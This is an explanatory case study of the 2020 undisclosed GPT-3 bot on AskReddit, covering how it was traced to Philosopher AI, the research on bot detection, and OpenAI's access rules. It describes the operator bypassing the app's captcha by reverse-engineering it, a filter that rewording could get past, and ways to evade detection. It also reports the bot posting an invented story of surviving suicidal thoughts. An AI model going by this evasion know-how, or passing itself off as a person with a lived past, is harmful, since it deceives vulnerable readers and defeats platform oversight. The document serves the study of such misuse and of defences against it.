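# The undisclosed GPT-3 bot thegentlemetre on Reddit, October 2020

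## GPT-3, Philosopher AI and the week of posts on AskReddit

In late September and early October 2020, a Reddit account named thegentlemetre posted hundreds of answers on AskReddit, a question forum with about 30 million members. The account did not disclose that the answers were written by GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. The bot got its text from Philosopher AI, a website and iPhone app by the Vancouver programmer Murat Ayfer, who had not agreed to this use. Philip Winston, a software engineer, became suspicious of how fast the account posted and raised the matter on a Reddit forum about GPT-3. Users there traced the text to the app, and Ayfer blocked the bot's access. The bot had been posting for more than a week by then, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020).

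### From a prompt to an essay

A language model continues a text it is given, called the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a short essay. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Training adjusted the model's 175 billion numerical settings until its predictions fitted that material well.

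No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or whether "I" refers to a person. If the prompt resembles a forum question, the model is likely to continue with the sort of answer people post there. When people would answer from their own lives, the continuation will usually include invented details of a life.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and offered access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send in text and get text back. The model returns a completion meant to match the pattern in the prompt, so a developer can steer it by putting a few examples there (OpenAI, 2020). The API opened as a private beta on 11 June 2020. Developers had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live. OpenAI named Reddit as one of the companies taking part in the beta, but nothing connects its participation with the bot.

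OpenAI, the model provider, ran GPT-3 and decided who could use the API. Ayfer, an app developer, had API access and used it to build a product for others. The app's users could get GPT-3's text without applying to OpenAI. AskReddit's readers had no dealings with OpenAI or the app, and no reason to know that either was involved.

Visitors to Philosopher AI typed in a question or topic and got back a short essay in the voice of a brooding philosopher. Ayfer, in *Philosopher AI*, a brief note on the product-listing site Product Hunt, called it an experiment in prompt engineering, which means wording prompts so that a model behaves as its user wants. The aim was a fairly consistent persona that avoided inappropriate content. An app of this sort adds its own text to the visitor's question to set up the character and style, sends the combined text to the API and displays the response.

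In The Next Web's profile of 24 August 2020, *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer*, Ayfer explained that the system "merely mimics opinions" and could give conflicting answers to the same question. The app also filtered out some sensitive topics, but a small rewording could get past the filter.

To run the bot, the unidentified person behind thegentlemetre needed a program that copied a question from AskReddit, submitted it to Philosopher AI as though a visitor had typed it, and posted the resulting essay as a comment.

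AskReddit suited a GPT-3 bot. Users post open-ended questions, which can serve as prompts almost unchanged. Anyone with an account can answer, and readers vote answers up or down. Answers with more upvotes tend to appear nearer the top, where more people see them. The questions mostly call for stories and opinions, so an answer can succeed without containing a single checkable fact, and its writer can leave after one comment. Upvotes are harder to interpret, because voting takes one click and a reader might upvote a story after believing it or after laughing at it.

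### What the account posted

The Next Web reported that the bot posted once a minute, while Gizmodo described long replies that sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. A person would find it hard to post that often or reply that quickly when the replies run to several paragraphs.

Neither rate can have held for the whole week. One post a minute would make 1,440 a day and just over 10,000 in seven days, but the reports agree that the total was in the hundreds. Even 999 posts at that rate would take less than 17 hours, about a tenth of a week. So the account must have posted in bursts, or much more slowly most of the time, and a reader who saw one of its comments during a quiet spell would not have seen it posting unusually fast.

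The posts were not copies of existing text, as far as Winston could determine. gleem reports this in *Is GPT-3 a Threat to Human Creativity and Intelligence?*, a Physics Forums discussion that summarises Winston's blog post. The posts varied a good deal in quality and subject, as four of them show.

The most popular post was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Cuthbertson's article for the Independent, *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020), reported that it drew hundreds of upvotes. The Next Web counted it among the bot's harmless and amusing posts. It is also the least troubling case, because people read AskReddit partly for tall tales, and these lose little when the author turns out to be a program.

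The bot's second answer replied to a request for a story that would keep anyone awake at night. In six very short paragraphs, it described non-human beings who came to this planet, altered its history and now secretly control its governments. It called them the Illuminati, the secret society of many conspiracy theories. Gizmodo's writer found the paragraphs simple but could easily believe that an average Reddit user had written them. The Next Web complained that some of the bot's posts promoted conspiracy theories, but it is debatable whether this one did. The user had requested something frightening, and a person might have written the same lines as a campfire story. But nothing in the text marks it as fiction, and there was no author whose intention could settle the question.

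The third reply came closest to revealing that the account was a bot. Someone had asked what people had bought most recently to keep up with the Joneses, an English idiom for matching the neighbours' spending. The reply began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Gizmodo judged the rest of it interesting and somewhat in context. A person who knew the idiom would have named a purchase. But the opening line could pass for a joke on a forum full of them, which is a reason to be careful about treating odd answers as proof that a machine wrote them.

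The fourth comment was on a thread asking people who had once had suicidal thoughts what had helped them. The bot answered as if it had been through this itself, and credited parents, teachers and friends with its survival. The whole account was invented. When The Next Web reported on it, the comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies. Its advice was unobjectionable, and none of the press reports describes a reader who came to harm. But the question asked for experience, so the answer's value to a struggling reader depended on someone having lived it, and those who replied were offering sympathy to a person who didn't exist.

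The 157 upvotes don't show that such a bot could powerfully sway opinion at scale, though Griffin (2020) took them as a sign of this in *A GPT-3 bot posted comments on Reddit all week and users approved*. They amount to about one vote for every 190,000 members of the forum, and upvoting a kind message about parents and teachers is no evidence that anyone changed their mind. The sincere replies are better evidence, but they show only that some people took the account for a person and answered it as one.

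Gizmodo's writer went through the threads and found many in which commenters talked to the bot without seeming to suspect anything, and plenty of others in which users called it out. Nobody appears to have counted either group. Cuthbertson wrote that the bot posted for more than a week before anyone realised what it was, but it went undetected only in the sense that no one had yet established which program was writing the posts or got it stopped.

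### The cut-off and what followed

The end of the bot's run of posts can be dated to within a day or two. Gizmodo reported that Winston's blog post appeared on a Tuesday, which was 6 October, and that Ayfer promised a repair two days before Gizmodo's own article.

| Date (2020) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | OpenAI opens its API as a private beta | OpenAI |
| 24 August | Philosopher AI is already in public use | The Next Web |
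| Late September | thegentlemetre begins its run on AskReddit | Counting back from "more than a week" in The Next Web |
| About 5 or 6 October | Ayfer confirms that the text comes from his app and says he is fixing its bot detection | Gizmodo |
| 6 October | Winston publishes his account of the bot | Gizmodo |
| 7 October | First press report: the account has made no further posts | The Next Web |
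| A couple of days after the cut-off | The account posts two one-sentence replies | Gizmodo |
| 12 October | The Independent reports the story | Cuthbertson |

Ayfer later told Gizmodo by email that the user had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to get around its captcha, a test meant to block programs. The long answers stopped once he closed that route. He had no control over the Reddit account, which stayed open, and hundreds of its old comments were still on the site when The Next Web wrote about them.

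The account then returned briefly, writing in a different style. When one user remarked that the bot would probably not do so well on a forum used by adults, thegentlemetre answered, "You're probably right." Gizmodo suspected that the account holder was now typing by hand. That seems the most likely explanation, because Philosopher AI produced essays, while the new replies were single sentences, one of them a dry response to a remark about the bot itself. But this is an inference from style, and a person using another text generator could have produced the same replies.

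### Where the accounts conflict

The reports on whether the account stopped posting are easy to reconcile. The Next Web found no further posts on 7 October, and Griffin repeated a month later that the bot had stopped, while Gizmodo saw the two short replies. The account lost its supply of GPT-3 text from Philosopher AI in early October but remained active for at least a few days afterwards.

The start date is even less clear. The bot's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, is *Incident 120*, which gives the date as 1 September 2020. That is five weeks before the exposure, whereas press reports describe about a week of posting. The entry relies on a single report, from The Next Web, and "more than a week" before 7 October would be an odd way to describe five weeks. The first of the month looks like a placeholder, and late September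 is the better date.

The entry names Ayfer and OpenAI as developers of the system, lists whoever deployed it as unknown and gives Reddit users as the harmed party, which fits the reports. Its other labels need more caution. The case is automatically classified as false or misleading information, with the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. A researcher who sorted incidents by intent would misclassify it, because someone had reverse-engineered an app to run this bot. The AI Incident Database's *Murat Ayfer* page also lists an unrelated case, number 356, dated 15 September, about offensive answers that Philosopher AI gave its own users on subjects such as feminism and Ethiopia.

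Cuthbertson says that the account posted on AskScience, a Reddit forum for science questions, as well as on AskReddit. Gizmodo says that it stuck to AskReddit, and The Next Web mentions no other forum. IBTimes' *Bot developed using OpenAI GPT-3 poses as human on Reddit* repeats the AskScience claim but credits it to the Independent, so the claim rests on one article. The IBTimes piece also attributes to Winston a question that, in Cuthbertson's version, another Reddit user asked. Whether the account posted on AskScience matters a little, because invented answers do more harm where readers want facts than where they want stories. The account's comment history would settle the question.

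Ayfer confirmed that his product, Philosopher AI, had generated the text, and he described the person responsible as a user who had broken into the app's workings. One magazine wrongly reported that Philosopher AI had claimed ownership of the bot.

That user's identity and the reason for the bot remain unknown. The reports contain no name and no statement, demand or boast from the account holder. Reverse-engineering an iPhone app takes some skill and patience, which makes an accident less likely, but a prank, a private experiment or a trial run for something else would each explain the bot about equally well.

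## How Reddit users identified the account and traced it to the app

Stopping the bot required discovering that a program was running the account, that GPT-3 was writing the text, and that the text came through Philosopher AI. Each discovery relied on a different clue, and no single person made all three.

### From a fast account to a named app

Suspicion began when a Reddit user asked, in a post since deleted, how thegentlemetre could produce so many long, thoughtful answers so rapidly. Gizmodo reported that Winston came across that post and began to investigate. Speed and length together are good evidence of automation. Posting a 200-word answer within a minute of the question would require typing more than three words a second, even with no time spent reading or thinking, and a fast typist manages one or two. But speed alone can't identify the program, because a simple script that pasted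 in old comments would be just as quick.

Winston then read through the account's answers, which reminded him of GPT-3 text he had seen elsewhere. This resemblance was stronger evidence in October 2020 than it would be now, because few other programs could keep to an arbitrary question for several paragraphs. Many of the answers were of a quality that Gizmodo had otherwise seen only in demonstrations of OpenAI's API. GPT-3 was therefore almost the only plausible explanation for an account that was automated, fluent and apparently not copying its answers. The answers did not show which GPT-3 user was running the account, so Winston raised the matter on the GPT-3 forum.

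A member of that forum named Wiskkey noticed that the answers had the same structure as those of Philosopher AI, according to The Next Web. One similarity, according to Gizmodo, was that the answers tended to be six paragraphs long, the most the app would produce. This is weak evidence on its own, because many people write six paragraphs, and the bot's answer to formerly suicidal users, as The Next Web printed it, has four.

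A better clue was the label "Phil. AI:" in an answer about Cthulhu, the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. It appeared twice, in the middle of paragraphs where it made no sense. The label probably came from the text that the app placed around each visitor's question. If that text marked the philosopher's lines with a name tag, a model that continues patterns would sometimes repeat the tag, and an account holder who posted the output without reading it would publish the tag too. A person writing their own answer would have had no reason to type it, except perhaps to implicate the app as a joke.

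Wiskkey told Ayfer about the posts, and Ayfer, who used the name spongesqueeze on Reddit, confirmed that his app had produced them. His confirmation was conclusive, unlike the resemblances, because the bot's requests had passed through his system and he gained nothing by admitting that its bot detection had failed.

### The claim that nobody noticed

Cuthbertson claimed that nobody realised the account was a bot for more than a week, and IBTimes went further, writing that users dealt with it "without raising suspicion". The idea may have come from Winston, whose blog post has "went undetected" in its web address. A forum summary of that post, *A bot fools humans on Reddit*, more cautiously describes participants as having no inkling "at least for the most part".

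The challenges that Gizmodo found in the threads contradict the stronger versions. Gizmodo's writer looked after Winston had gone public and did not say when users made the challenges, so some may have come from people who had already heard the news. But the deleted post about the account's pace came before Winston's investigation, and one suspicious reader is enough to refute "no one". AskReddit threads also tend to go quiet within a day or two, so users probably wrote many of the other challenges while the bot was still running.

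These suspicions didn't stop the account because each stayed in the thread where it arose. Someone reading the Illuminati story would have had to open the account's history to learn that another user had called the account a bot under a question about shopping, and few people do that after reading one comment. "Bot" is also a routine insult on Reddit, so the accusation is easy to ignore.

It was also unclear whom to tell. Reddit could close an automated account, but any single comment looked like a plausible answer to the question. OpenAI could act against misuse of GPT-3, but many products used the model. Only the app's name led to someone who could stop the bot from getting text by fixing a single fault. Winston looked at many posts together and showed them to people who knew the products built on GPT-3 well enough to recognise the app.

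### Whether readers can tell by the wording

The episode is poor evidence of how well people recognise machine text. Nobody counted how often AskReddit users accuse human writers of being bots, so there is no baseline for the accusations against thegentlemetre. Most readers also skim, and nobody had asked them to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the comments. Readers who suspected a bot and scrolled on left no record, so the sincere replies do not show what share of readers were fooled.

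Within a year, Clark, August and colleagues ran a controlled test, reported in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). They gave 780 online workers five passages each, some written by people and some by a model. The passages were stories, news articles or recipes of at least 100 words, and the human stories came from Reddit. Workers judging GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, were right 57.9% of the time. Those judging GPT-3 were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and marked only 36% of its stories as machine-written.

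The workers' reasons help explain the result. They mentioned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as meaning, even though GPT-3 was good at all three. They also cited the same features as evidence of both human and machine authorship. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people, and the best raised accuracy to about 55%.

These workers knew that some passages were machine-written, which AskReddit's readers did not, but they could not see an account's history or when it posted. The experiment therefore suggests that an ordinary reader judging the bot's answers by wording alone would have been guessing. This is consistent with what happened on Reddit, where users first became suspicious because of how quickly the account posted.

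Winston and Wiskkey were not ordinary readers, however, and familiarity with a model's output seems to help a great deal in recognizing it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid annotators to judge non-fiction articles, half of them written by recent models. Four people who seldom or never used such models for writing identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles, but they also mislabeled about half of the human-written ones and were still confident in their judgments. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 92.7% and rarely mislabeled a human-written article. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

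Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues picked four of them because they resembled an early high scorer. The skill also depended partly on the model. One annotator who relied on telltale words did worse on articles by Claude, whose typical words they didn't know. In 2020, very few people had read enough GPT-3 text to have this skill. Inexperienced readers seem to have remained near chance since then. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six later experiments in which 4,600 participants were 50 to 52% accurate on machine-written self-descriptions.

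### What a more careful account holder could hide

Most of the clues that exposed thegentlemetre came from careless mistakes. The account holder could have used one line of code to delete "Phil. AI:" wherever it appeared, another to drop a paragraph or two from each answer, and a timer to limit the account to a few comments a day. The style was harder to change in 2020, because the account holder reached GPT-3 through an app that imposed its own persona, and would have had to rewrite the answers by hand. Someone using a current model can ask for another style, though that doesn't always fool experienced readers. When Russell and colleagues had a model write 30 articles meant to sound human, a majority vote of five experts still identified them all as AI-written, although one of the five didn't identify any.

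Covert AI accounts have since posted at a slower pace. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes AI accounts on the debate forum r/changemyview that made more than a thousand comments over several months. A thousand comments in four months is about eight a day, shared among several accounts, which is a rate a person could manage.

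Lohn and Musser nevertheless saw very little hope of detecting bots by what they write. In *Disinformation at Scale*, their slides for a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference, they thought the best bet was to look for accounts and networks that post too much. Their reasoning applies to campaigns that need scale. An operator who wanted to write 1% of the messages on a platform that carries 850 million a day would need about 350,000 accounts if each posted 24 times a day. If each account posted less often, the operator would need even more of them, and large networks of accounts leave traces of their own. Thegentlemetre reportedly posted once a minute, 60 times the rate assumed for each of these accounts.

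The argument is sound for mass propaganda but much weaker for a case like this one, because a single invented memory in a thread about suicide can mislead the person who asked, however much the account posts that day. High volume is also normal for useful bots. AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation program, has commented more than 600 million times, so a platform that looks for heavy posting has to know which heavy posters are legitimate.

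### Measuring machine text on Reddit

Later researchers have tried to measure how much of Reddit is machine-written. For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected comments from 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024 and kept the 9.0 million that were at least 250 tokens long. They scored these with Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a small language model to check whether a text's words are more predictable than expected. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

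By this strict standard, machine text was rare overall, but it peaked at 8.46% on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.33% on r/askscience in July 2023. Forums on suicide and mental health had very little. About 2% of active users posted all of it. Votes did not help identify it, because machine and human comments differed clearly in popularity in 26 of 102 comparisons, and the machine comments were more popular in 25 of those.

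The highest figure is also the least secure. La Cava and colleagues found traces of machine text on r/teenagers even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These texts were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and the researchers suggest that primitive text generators wrote them. It seems at least as likely that bored teenagers did, because repetition makes text predictable and so raises the score. The estimates could also be too low. Relaxing the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimated share, and the length limit excluded short comments, so the bot's Illuminati story, at about 95 words, would not have been counted.

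Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They had four models write replies to real Reddit posts and tested whether detectors could distinguish these from human comments. They measured the chance that a detector scores a machine reply higher than a human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.794 for GPT-4o but only 0.552 to 0.664 for the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but scored only 0.698 for GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. La Cava and colleagues studied longer comments, which are easier to classify, but their totals are still best read as minimums.

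Ibrahim and Zaki then scored 223,775 real comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. Machine text had not increased more in advice forums than in hobby forums. The difference measured with Binoculars was minus 0.5 percentage points, plus or minus roughly three points. This comparison would miss a uniform rise across Reddit and any replies that neither detector can identify, so it doesn't show what share of Reddit as a whole is machine-written. It does count against the idea that detectable machine answers have flooded advice forums.

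In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) counted accounts instead of texts. They took 3,389 accounts that users had labelled by replying "good bot" or "bad bot", sorted them into 18 types and found that the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022. An account needed ten such votes to qualify, so a covert bot could enter the data only after readers had caught it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount covert bots, and the decline they found is mostly in helpful ones.

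More aggressive detection would find more bots but also lead to more accusations against people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit forum where members judge images and other media together. The odds that they would mistake an authentic post for AI rose by about 16% a month. Software also makes such mistakes, and may make them more often for some groups than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. With other features of the text held constant, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums, and 50% higher once all posts were cut to the same length. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic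 from the forum and tested only this one old detector, so the gap may differ in size with newer tools.

Even a low error rate matters on a forum where nearly everyone is human. If 100 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, a detector that catches all 100 but also flags 1.5% of the human comments will wrongly flag about 149.

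## Controlling access to a model reached through someone else's app

Readers and detection tools can catch a bot only after it has posted. OpenAI tried to prevent misuse earlier by deciding who could use GPT-3 and for what.

### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API

On the API's launch page, as it stood on 18 September 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing its models openly. Selling access helped pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that a free download would mainly have benefited big companies. And OpenAI could restrict access to an API if someone misused it, but could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

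OpenAI used that control to limit the API to approved customers and uses. Before an application could go live, its developer had to pass a production review, in which OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI also said it would end access for intentional deception, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and for applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

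This last rule made developers responsible for people whom OpenAI had never vetted. The account holder was only Ayfer's user, so the bot's requests reached OpenAI through Philosopher AI, mixed with those of other visitors. OpenAI could not learn in advance how strangers would use a finished product, even by questioning its developer carefully.

Griffin wrote that many people thought letting more researchers examine the code and explore what the model could do would be safer in the long run than keeping it closed. That might have led to better detectors or a clearer view of GPT-3's faults, but it would not have stopped this bot, because the weakness was in the app and could not have been found by studying the model.

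### The safeguards around Philosopher AI

OpenAI was most wary of applications that let people easily produce large amounts of text from any prompt. It listed seven kinds of constraint that could make such applications safer, and Philosopher AI had several of them.

| Constraint on OpenAI's list | In Philosopher AI | During the bot's run |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | None known; the app answered automatically | No person had to approve an answer before the bot posted it |
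| End-user restrictions | A captcha and a ban on automated use | Failed when the account holder got round the captcha |
| Content filtering | A filter that refused many queries | Did not stop an answer about suicidal thoughts |
| Post-processing of outputs | Unknown | The stray label "Phil. AI:" reached Reddit |
| Length limits | At most six paragraphs per answer; any limit on questions is unknown | No obstacle, because six paragraphs is long for a Reddit comment |
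| Active monitoring | Ayfer had total figures for use; whether he watched individual users is unknown | Did not expose the bot in more than a week |
| Topic limits | Refusals on some sensitive subjects | Left most AskReddit questions open |

Ayfer estimated that the content filter blocked about half of the roughly 750,000 queries visitors had entered by early September 2020, according to Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020). The Next Web had reported in August that he described the project as partly an experiment in output safety.

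But the filter was also erratic. A reporter tried a range of sensitive questions on the app for The Next Web's *GPT-3’s bigotry is exactly why devs shouldn’t use the internet to train* (2020), published about a week before the bot's run. The app refused almost anything containing the word "black", including most questions about the colour. It would not discuss how to heal America's racial divide but did discuss how to end racism. It refused "LGBTQ rights", yet produced bigoted text in reply to "what is a transsexual?" and "is it good to be queer?" When the reporter tried these two questions again, the app blocked the first but still answered the second. Ayfer seems to have been adjusting the filter during the reporter's tests.

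Other users had similar experiences that month. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 356* includes a tweet from someone who asked for a philosophical text about Ethiopia and got one that was factually wrong and grossly racist.

These results suggest that the filter relied heavily on particular words in the question. A better filter would have blocked some offensive answers but done little about the deception on Reddit. The invented story of recovering from suicidal thoughts contained nothing offensive to block, and the filter had no information about where the text would appear.

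No published record shows whether Philosopher AI had passed OpenAI's review. According to *Going live*, a chapter in a Packt book on building with GPT-3, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people. A developer who went live without approval could lose API access immediately. Philosopher AI had far more than five users, but the book may describe a later version of the rule, and the app was already public when OpenAI updated its launch page in September.

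If OpenAI had approved the app, its reviewers had accepted a very open-ended product whose bot detection could fail unnoticed, which would be a mistake of judgement. If it had not, an app already in the news had run for weeks without a mandatory check, which would be a failure to enforce the rules. OpenAI may also have knowingly tolerated public demonstrations during the beta. The missing record therefore matters to anyone using this case as evidence about pre-launch review.

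### What Ayfer cut off

Ayfer's repair stopped the bot from using Philosopher AI but left the Reddit account open. The account holder could presumably still have typed questions into the app by hand and copied the answers to Reddit. Neither Gizmodo nor The Next Web mentions any action by OpenAI, although a broken bot check is arguably an insufficient guardrail.

Ayfer told Gizmodo that he had built the app to gain experience with the problems of releasing AI systems to the public, so that he could apply it to more serious products. He concluded that all AI products need excellent testing frameworks and abuse prevention systems. He also needed to monitor the app in use, because testing before release finds only the faults that a developer thinks to look for. Nothing alerted him that his check had stopped working, so the bot lasted more than a week.

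### Who paid, and what a quota would have caught

The bot was cheap to run. OpenAI later gave the price of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, as roughly $60 per million tokens on its form for requesting a pre-launch review. Suppose the bot posted 500 answers and each used 750 tokens, counting both the prompt and the essay:

500 × 750 = 375,000 tokens

0.375 million × $60 = $22.50

The assumed 750 tokens may be a little low. Ayfer put the average at 1,000 in figures quoted by Synced, because the app sent several background prompts for each essay. That would raise the cost to $30. He also told Tech Monitor (2020) that 850,000 queries would have cost him close to $18,000. If half of them produced an essay, each essay cost about 4.2 cents and 500 cost about $21, slightly less than the 750-token estimate.

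OpenAI would have billed Ayfer for this, not the account holder, who was using a free app. It may have charged nothing for some of the answers. The API was free until 1 October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap*, and the bot probably started posting in late September.

The price of GPT-3 did nothing to discourage the person misusing it. Ayfer was already thinking about charging users, and told Tech Monitor that OpenAI's pricing would make sense only if developers passed the cost on. A charge of a few cents per essay would hardly have deterred someone willing to reverse-engineer an app, but a payment might have given Ayfer a name or a card to block.

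Ayfer was also unlikely to notice the bot from his bill. He estimated that the app had produced about 400,000 essays in its first two or three weeks. Another 500 for the bot would equal one for every 800 of those, far less than the ordinary day-to-day variation, unless traffic had fallen a great deal by October.

A quota for each user would have limited the bot's output and made it much easier to detect. If Philosopher AI had allowed each user 20 essays a day, a bot posting once a minute would have reached the limit in 20 minutes, and over ten days it could have posted at most 200 answers instead of 500. A user who reached the limit every day would also have stood out in the app's records, even if the total bill looked normal.

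But a quota works only if the app can tell which requests come from the same user. Someone who can get around a captcha might also be able to pose as 25 different people. A quota also limits only the number of answers, so a single harmful one would still get through.

OpenAI would have needed limits or records for each of the app's users to tell the bot apart from everyone else. A quota on Ayfer's account alone could not have stopped the bot, because an allowance large enough for hundreds of thousands of essays could easily cover a few hundred more.

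### How OpenAI's rules changed

Nothing on record connects the later changes in OpenAI's rules with thegentlemetre. Several of them do bear on the same problem, though.

On 26 February 2021 OpenAI "clarified" that it did not permit Tweet and Instagram generators, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). The wording suggests that it had already been rejecting such apps. An archived version of its rules shows that OpenAI once required developers of social media applications to get approval before they began. Neither rule would clearly have covered Philosopher AI, because Ayfer presented it as a pocket philosopher and it generated social media posts only once the account holder connected it to Reddit.

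OpenAI also relied on length limits. Its guidelines sometimes allowed apps that summarised text if they accepted no more than 150 tokens and used OpenAI's content filter. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether this meant 150 tokens per user or per API call. The questioner took another member's answer to mean that an app might be approved even if it split a 600-token text into four calls, in which case the limit would have restricted very little.

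OpenAI came to doubt the value of limits on output length. It explained in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had capped the length of generated text because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI now thought that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. The Reddit bot's Illuminati story, at fewer than 100 words, fits this finding. By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, including for spam promoting dubious medical products and for racist role-play, which had featured less prominently in its early risk assessments.

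Access became much easier on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI ended the API's waiting list for developers in supported countries, though it still reviewed apps before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). Its new content rules prohibited spam and deception, as well as knowingly allowing others to produce them. Ayfer probably would not have broken this last rule during the bot's run, because he learned of the bot only at the end.

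On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. They could launch after submitting a short form, on which OpenAI asked them to confirm that they followed its rules and were sending end-user IDs, codes that an app attaches to each request to show which user made it. The IDs came closest to fixing the weakness that the Reddit bot had exploited. With reliable IDs, OpenAI could have seen that one user of Philosopher AI was requesting hundreds of essays, even though all the requests came through Ayfer's account. But the IDs are only as reliable as the app's ability to tell its users apart.

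Fifteen days later, on 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would use automated and manual methods to look for violations. Monitoring is the more useful approach in a case like this one, because the misuse began after the app was public. A reviewer could still have helped by asking Ayfer what would happen if his captcha failed.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid deceit, spam, impersonation and bypassing OpenAI's safeguards. They also bring back advance approval, but only for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. An app that uses a model to power its own features does not need approval for that reason alone, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that the other rules still apply to it.

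Philosopher AI would probably be exempt today. It gave GPT-3 a persona and returned finished essays, so it looks much more like an app than a reseller of model access. But the account holder used it to reach GPT-3, and a rule based on what a service is designed to do will not cover that use.

Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that approved intermediaries must keep safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and coordinate their enforcement, so that a user banned from one service cannot move to another. These duties would have been relevant to thegentlemetre. The article also suggests a commercial motive, since some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5 to 30% of OpenAI's official price, which costs OpenAI revenue. Both explanations may be true, so the new rule is weak evidence that OpenAI has become more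 worried about bots like thegentlemetre.

For ordinary apps, responsibility still lies mostly with the developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that their users follow the API documentation. This gives OpenAI grounds to act against a careless developer, but it does not help developers spot bots.

### Borrowed access and open models

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 without OpenAI's approval before the Reddit bot did. In July 2020 he started a blog of GPT-3 articles under the name Adolos. He had no access to the API, so a PhD student with access agreed to run his prompts, according to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020). Porr supplied a headline and introduction, chose the best of several outputs and published it with very little editing. One article reached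 the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the blog had 26,000 views in a week.

Many news reports treated these figures as proof that GPT-3 had fooled thousands of people. TechTalks was unconvinced, because a view shows only that someone clicked on a headline, and Porr had written the headlines. Only one of the 22 Hacker News comment threads expressed approval of the article's points. Most were about commenters' own struggles with productivity.

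Porr's route to GPT-3 is harder to block with technical measures than the bot's. The PhD student who lent Porr access had permission to use the API and shared it willingly, whereas Ayfer did not know that he was supplying a bot. A captcha would have made no difference to Porr, and a quota very little, since a blog needs only a few articles. Human review is also no protection when the reviewer is trying to pass the text off as human, as Porr was when he read the outputs and picked the most convincing. That left OpenAI with punishing the student or refusing Porr access. Porr had applied for an account but still did not have one when The Verge published *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts*, and he thought that OpenAI might be upset about the experiment.

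The developer of an openly released model may have no access to withdraw. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, made a model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher took GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download, and trained it further on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist content. Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling users it was a bot, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

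Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled it. This prevented further downloads from the site but did not affect existing copies. EleutherAI could not have stopped the bot the way Ayfer stopped thegentlemetre, because Kilcher did not depend on EleutherAI's computers. Only Kilcher could turn the bot off, though 4chan's moderators could try to block its posts.

GPT-J was much smaller than GPT-3, but larger open models soon followed. BLOOM, released in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Few people could run a model of that size at home, as OpenAI had argued in 2020, but they could pay someone else to run it. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* mentions one company offering BLOOM for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens, when OpenAI had until recently charged 6 cents for its largest model. That company could also cut off a customer,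 but the customer could then use the same model elsewhere. OpenAI's power to withdraw access is therefore most useful when its model can do something that open models can't, and by 2022 open models could also write plausible answers on AskReddit.

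## Telling people that they are reading a bot

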